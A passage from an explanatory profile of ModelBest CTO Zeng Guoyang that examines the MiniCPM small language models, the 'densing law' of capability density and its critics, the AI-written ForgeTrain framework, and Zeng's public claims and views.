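On 22 July 2026, a promotional article on 中金在线 about the television award still gave Zeng's title as co-founder and chief technology officer. A month later the Beijing Youth Daily introduced him only as co-founder, probably for short, since the article quotes him on the company's technology throughout. As chief technology officer he is in charge of developing the models, and he often speaks for the company in public. His name is on the company's main papers, but other people led most of the experiments in them.

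### The first MiniCPM

ModelBest and the Tsinghua lab released MiniCPM on 1 February 2024. The larger of its two versions has 2.4 billion parameters, plus 0.3 billion in the table that turns tokens into numbers. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) explain in *MiniCPM* how they chose the model's training settings.

A full training run costs too much to repeat with dozens of different settings, so the team first tried the settings on tiny models. One setting is the batch size, the amount of text a model reads before each update of its parameters. A batch that is too large wastes text and computation, and one that is too small requires too many updates. The team trained models of 9, 30 and 170 million parameters with six batch sizes each. The best batch size, in tokens, was about 1.21 billion divided by L^6.24, where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. At a loss of 2.5 the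 formula gives roughly 4 million tokens, and the team used 3.93 million in the full run.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. The best rate normally changes with model size, which would make tiny models a poor guide to larger ones. The team used published rules for rescaling a network as it gets wider and deeper, and the best rate then stayed near 0.01 from 40 million to 500 million parameters. It was also near 0.01 in a check at 2.1 billion.

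They also changed the learning-rate schedule. Most developers lowered the rate gradually along a cosine curve. This works best when the curve ends exactly where training does, so developers had to decide in advance how much text to use. MiniCPM's schedule, called warmup-stable-decay, raises the rate quickly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end, when the loss drops sharply. Lowering it over the last 10 per cent of the tokens was enough, but 2.5 per cent was not.

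With this schedule, a developer can save the model at any point in the constant stage, then either finish training from there or continue the constant stage. Comparing six model sizes on six amounts of text would take 36 full runs with the cosine curve, but only six long runs and some short endings with the new schedule. Hu and colleagues used such a comparison to estimate that the best use of a fixed computing budget is about 192 tokens per parameter, against 20 in an influential study from 2022. They trained MiniCPM itself on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 460 per parameter.

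This much training saves computation once the model is in use. In one experiment, a model with 36 million parameters matched one with 170 million after using about four times as much computation in training, and then needed only about a fifth as much for each answer.

In the final stage the team mixed questions and answers, including school exercises and programming problems, into the ordinary text. This raised the 2.4B model's score on C-Eval, a Chinese-language knowledge test, from 40.0 to 52.6, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 42.3. Some of that gain may come from practice at exam questions rather than wider ability.

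### Did a 2B model beat two 8B models?

Zeng told the Beijing Youth Daily in August 2026 that the first MiniCPM, with only 2B parameters, had beaten 8B models from Google and the European company Mistral. The Google and Mistral models in the paper are Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The table gives average scores on all eleven tests, on the two Chinese tests and on the other nine, followed by scores on two individual tests.

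| Model | All eleven | Two Chinese | Nine others | MMLU (knowledge, in English) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.4B | 52.3 | 51.1 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.2 | 43.4 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 49.5 | 59.7 | 47.2 | 57.7 | 41.2 |

MiniCPM effectively tied with Google's model overall, leading by a tenth of a point only because of the two Chinese tests. Its lead over Mistral was clearer, but MiniCPM had already been fine-tuned on questions and answers, while the Mistral model was only pre-trained. Hu and colleagues also compared chat versions, and MiniCPM led Mistral's first release by 7.2 points but the improved second release by only 0.7. Zeng therefore recalled the Mistral comparison fairly, but he overstated the result against Google's model and slightly exaggerated the difference in size. Matching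 models about three times as large was still a very good result for a small company.

Zeng's credited role in the paper was small, and he is listed 22nd of 25 authors. According to the note on contributions, Hu Shengding led the project and took part in every aspect of it, while Zeng was one of five people who "offered essential resources", along with Liu, Sun and Li Dahai. That is a manager's contribution, which may well include the decision to use scarce computing power on a small model, but it does not make him the designer of the method.

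### The densing law

MiniCPM raised the question of how to compare a good small model with an ordinary large one. In December 2024, *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called capability density. Zeng is the fourth of its ten authors, five of whom worked at ModelBest.

A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. If a model with 2 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

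Nobody trains a reference model of every size, so the researchers estimate the first number from a curve. They trained six small models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on the text used for MiniCPM-3-4B. They then fitted the loss on the correct test answers to the formula

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Models this small mostly guess at random on hard tests, so the formula alone cannot predict a score. For the second step the researchers took larger, well-trained models and fitted an S-shaped curve linking loss to score. To find a model's density, they read these curves backwards, from its score to a loss and from the loss to a size, on the assumption that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

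They applied this to 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density reached to date grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 3.3 months. The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

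If density doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about 10.8-fold in a year (2 to the power of 12/3.5). A developer could match today's best 8B model a year from now with about 0.74B parameters. The result is sensitive to the doubling time. With the preprint's more exact figure of 95 days, density would grow 14-fold in a year and the model would need 0.56B parameters.

One of the paper's findings is in tension with Zeng's earlier work on BMCook, a tool he helped build in 2022 that made models smaller by pruning and distilling them. Xiao and colleagues found that models made in these ways usually had a lower density than the originals, perhaps because their developers had not trained them enough afterwards. Of the compressed models they examined, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. This supports ModelBest's later approach of training a small model thoroughly from the start.

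### How far to trust the law

The law is based on five tests, and Xiao and colleagues accept that developers can prepare a model for well-known tests. They left out fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning data may resemble the test questions, and planned to use newly written tests in future. They also admit that leaving those models out doesn't solve the problem, since many developers now put the same kind of data into pre-training. MiniCPM's final stage is an example. Some of the measured growth in density is therefore probably due to better preparation for tests, though it is hard to say how much.

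The choice of reference model also matters. The reference curve comes from ModelBest's own data and models, and its smallest models are used to represent ones a thousand times larger. A different reference would change the doubling time only if its curve had a different shape, which is quite possible over such a range. If it doubled every model's estimated size, all the densities would double and the trend would be just as steep.

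Estimating the size of strong models is also difficult. The reference model always trains on 1 trillion tokens, whereas Llama-3 trained on 15 trillion. The term b/D^β is therefore constant, and no reference model of any size can have a loss below it. As a model's estimated loss approaches this limit, a small gain in score produces a huge gain in estimated size.

The fixed amount of text also means that density rises when developers train for longer. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth to more and better training text. A smaller model of equal ability is cheaper to run but may therefore cost more to train. This trade-off suits a company that puts one model into hundreds of thousands of cars better than a laboratory that will use its model only a few times.

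Bojie Li raises the most important outside objection to the densing law in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), arguing that better training can pack reasoning into fewer parameters, but not facts. A model cannot deduce the year a particular student contest began, so it has to store it, and earlier research suggests that a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure, and used them to compare 100 open models of known size and date. For models of equal size, the share of correct answers rose by 0.0013 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law applied to facts, it should have risen by 0.0129 a month.

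Bojie Li describes this as a falsification of the densing law, though he accepts that the law holds for reasoning and following instructions. A forum post checking his study, *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show that GPT-5.5 has 9.7T parameters?*, disputes that description. It calls the densing law paper "very suspect" but points out that Li's result shows only that open models of a given size are not improving on his questions. This objection seems right, because the original five tests mostly measure other things.

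His distinction also fits the first MiniCPM, which led Gemma and Mistral in mathematics but trailed them by 7 to 9 points on MMLU, the English knowledge test. But it makes "knowledge density" (知识密度), one of the company's favourite terms and the usual name for the measure in Chinese newspapers, look badly chosen, because knowledge shows the least sign of getting denser. Zeng's terms "intelligence density", from his award speech, and "capability density", from a speech that June, are better.

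### MiniCPM5, ForgeTrain and cars

The series has since reached MiniCPM5. According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page, the first MiniCPM5 model has 1.08 billion parameters and can answer at once or reason first. After pre-training, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train separate "teacher" models for mathematics, programming, writing and other subjects. They then had the final model write its own answers and trained it to match the choices the teachers would have made in them. These two steps raised its average score in mathematics, programming and following instructions by about 16 points.

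OpenBMB claims the best results among open models of about this size, but its comparison covers only a few rivals with 0.6 to 1.2 billion parameters. The Beijing Youth Daily and ITBear's *28岁面壁智能CTO曾国洋*, an unsigned profile from July 2026, say that the "latest" MiniCPM has 2B parameters and beats 8B competitors. They seem to have applied a 2024 claim to a newer model.

ForgeTrain, the software that ModelBest now uses for training, is a successor to BMTrain and was written by AI. Starting from an empty folder, the AI took about two days to produce a framework faster than one that engineers had refined for years, according to 胡说成理 (2026), in *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？*, an admiring column contributed to the technology site TMTPost. ModelBest began the project in March 2026 and was training MiniCPM models with it by May. A related system, ForgeKernel, writes the low-level routines that run on the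 chips. In a public test at the end of October, it worked for 22.5 hours without human help and wrote a routine that ran in 472 microseconds, compared with 518 for the version by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

胡说成理 traces the idea to Liu, who wanted a "lithography machine" for large models, and names Li Yuxuan, another ModelBest scientist, as one of the main people behind it. The column dates Liu's proposal to the end of 2024, but he had already used the phrase that June in the interview with 杨 and colleagues. ITBear links ForgeTrain to Zeng's team and describes it as a five-level system for managing data and deployment, but it seems to be confusing ForgeTrain with the company's separate scheme for grading training data. Zeng is responsible for this work as chief technology officer, but his personal part in it is undocumented.

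The company's newest function for cars deals with accidents. Product manager Qian Bingqin told the Beijing Youth Daily that after a collision, the model in the car takes 30 seconds to a minute to check the vehicle's faults and camera images, and provides instructions on what to photograph. A larger cloud model, reached through the driver's phone, then estimates who was at fault and what the repair will cost. Cars with this function were due to go on sale by the end of 2026.

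### Zeng on small models and open source

The accident function illustrates Zeng's view, in the same August 2026 article, that on-device and cloud models complement each other rather than compete. Basic controls such as the windows need a local model, while harder analysis can go to a data centre. He has also argued, as 中金在线 reported in July, that supercomputers, cloud services and personal devices have always coexisted and that AI will develop the same way. His position is more modest than the company's publicity, which describes on-device models as freeing AI from the constraints of the cloud, and more convincing, especially if small models cannot hold many obscure facts.

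Zeng made the economic case on 24 June 2026 at an APEC forum for small and medium-sized businesses in Shenzhen. 中金在线's *面壁智能曾国洋出席APEC中小企业工商论坛，以「多快好省」加速大模型普惠创新* (2026), another piece of company publicity, summarises the speech. Zeng told the forum that developers now competed on capability density and practical results instead of size. As density rises, a firm needs less computing power for the same quality. He argued that open source helps further, because a small firm can build on a free model instead of paying to develop one, and loses less when an experiment fails.

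The first argument is too sweeping as a description of the whole industry, since the largest laboratories have continued to build very large models. The second is sound but incomplete, because a free model removes only one obstacle for small firms, and the article itself also lists a lack of skilled staff.

### The Stanford case and competition with the United States

Open release has risks for the developer too. In 2024, three students at Stanford University presented an AI model that copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a ModelBest model that can interpret images. Zeng gave his account to 杨 and colleagues about three weeks later. ModelBest first heard of the copying from users of the code-sharing site GitHub, then found evidence that the students had put a new "shell" on its work. The students apologised by email and deleted the code and the product. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's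 AI laboratory, publicly criticised them and praised MiniCPM.

Zeng responded calmly, saying that he had felt a lot of support and that more people now knew Chinese open models deserved attention. Asked whether China had taken the lead, he replied that neither country was simply ahead and that each kept overtaking the other. He was right not to make more of the case. The copied model was itself built on Llama 3, from the American company Meta, as its name indicates. Building on an open model is normal, and the students' offence was to present someone else's work as their own.

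Liu, less optimistic in the same interview, called the repeated development of similar basic models in China a waste. He thought the country lacked the automated systems that let a small team at OpenAI build something new. ForgeTrain is partly a response to that criticism.

### AI and human work

In June 2024 Zeng expected AI to make people more productive as an assistant, without completely replacing them. He still found the idea of full replacement rather attractive, telling 杨 and colleagues that people might then do more creative things or whatever they especially wanted to do. He also described his work as creating a "new intelligent life form", an expression of enthusiasm rather than a claim that MiniCPM is alive, and said he would rather be called an "AI artist" than a genius.

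In August 2026, Zeng told the Beijing Youth Daily that he had been writing code for nearly 20 years and could clearly feel AI's effect on programmers and the software industry. He said some programmers refused to believe that AI could write code, while others were trying to run one-person companies with it. He advised accepting the change, because resisting the trend would not stop it. He did not return to the question of whether AI would replace programmers altogether, or say what should happen to those who lose their jobs.

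### Privacy, reliability and "safer" AI

When Zeng talks about safety, he mostly means privacy and reliability. He told the Beijing Youth Daily that an on-device model keeps working when the connection fails, and that users need not worry about leaks because the model processes their conversations and documents on the device.

A local model keeps working when the connection is lost, but it can still give a wrong answer. Whether it keeps data private depends on the product. The accident function, for example, sends results from the car to the driver's phone and a cloud model. Zeng also hopes for an assistant like Jarvis in the *Iron Man* films, which understands what its user wants with hardly a word. ITBear describes his plan for a system that learns a person's habits and acts without waiting for instructions. Such an assistant would need a detailed record of its user's life, and anyone who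 got into the device could read it.

In his award speech in July 2026, Zeng promised "safer" on-device AI, as easy to get as water and electricity. (The company dates the ceremony to 19 July, but DoNews' *面壁智能CTO曾国洋获评2026年度AI人物* (2026), published that morning, gives the 18th.) His word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety and security. He did not explain it, but given his other remarks, he probably meant data protection.

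The profiles and speeches consulted contain no statement by Zeng on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend), catastrophic risks from AI or how governments should regulate it. On the MiniCPM5-1B page, OpenBMB warns that the model may produce inaccurate, biased or unsafe answers and makes users responsible for checking them and adding safeguards, but this is not a personal statement by Zeng.
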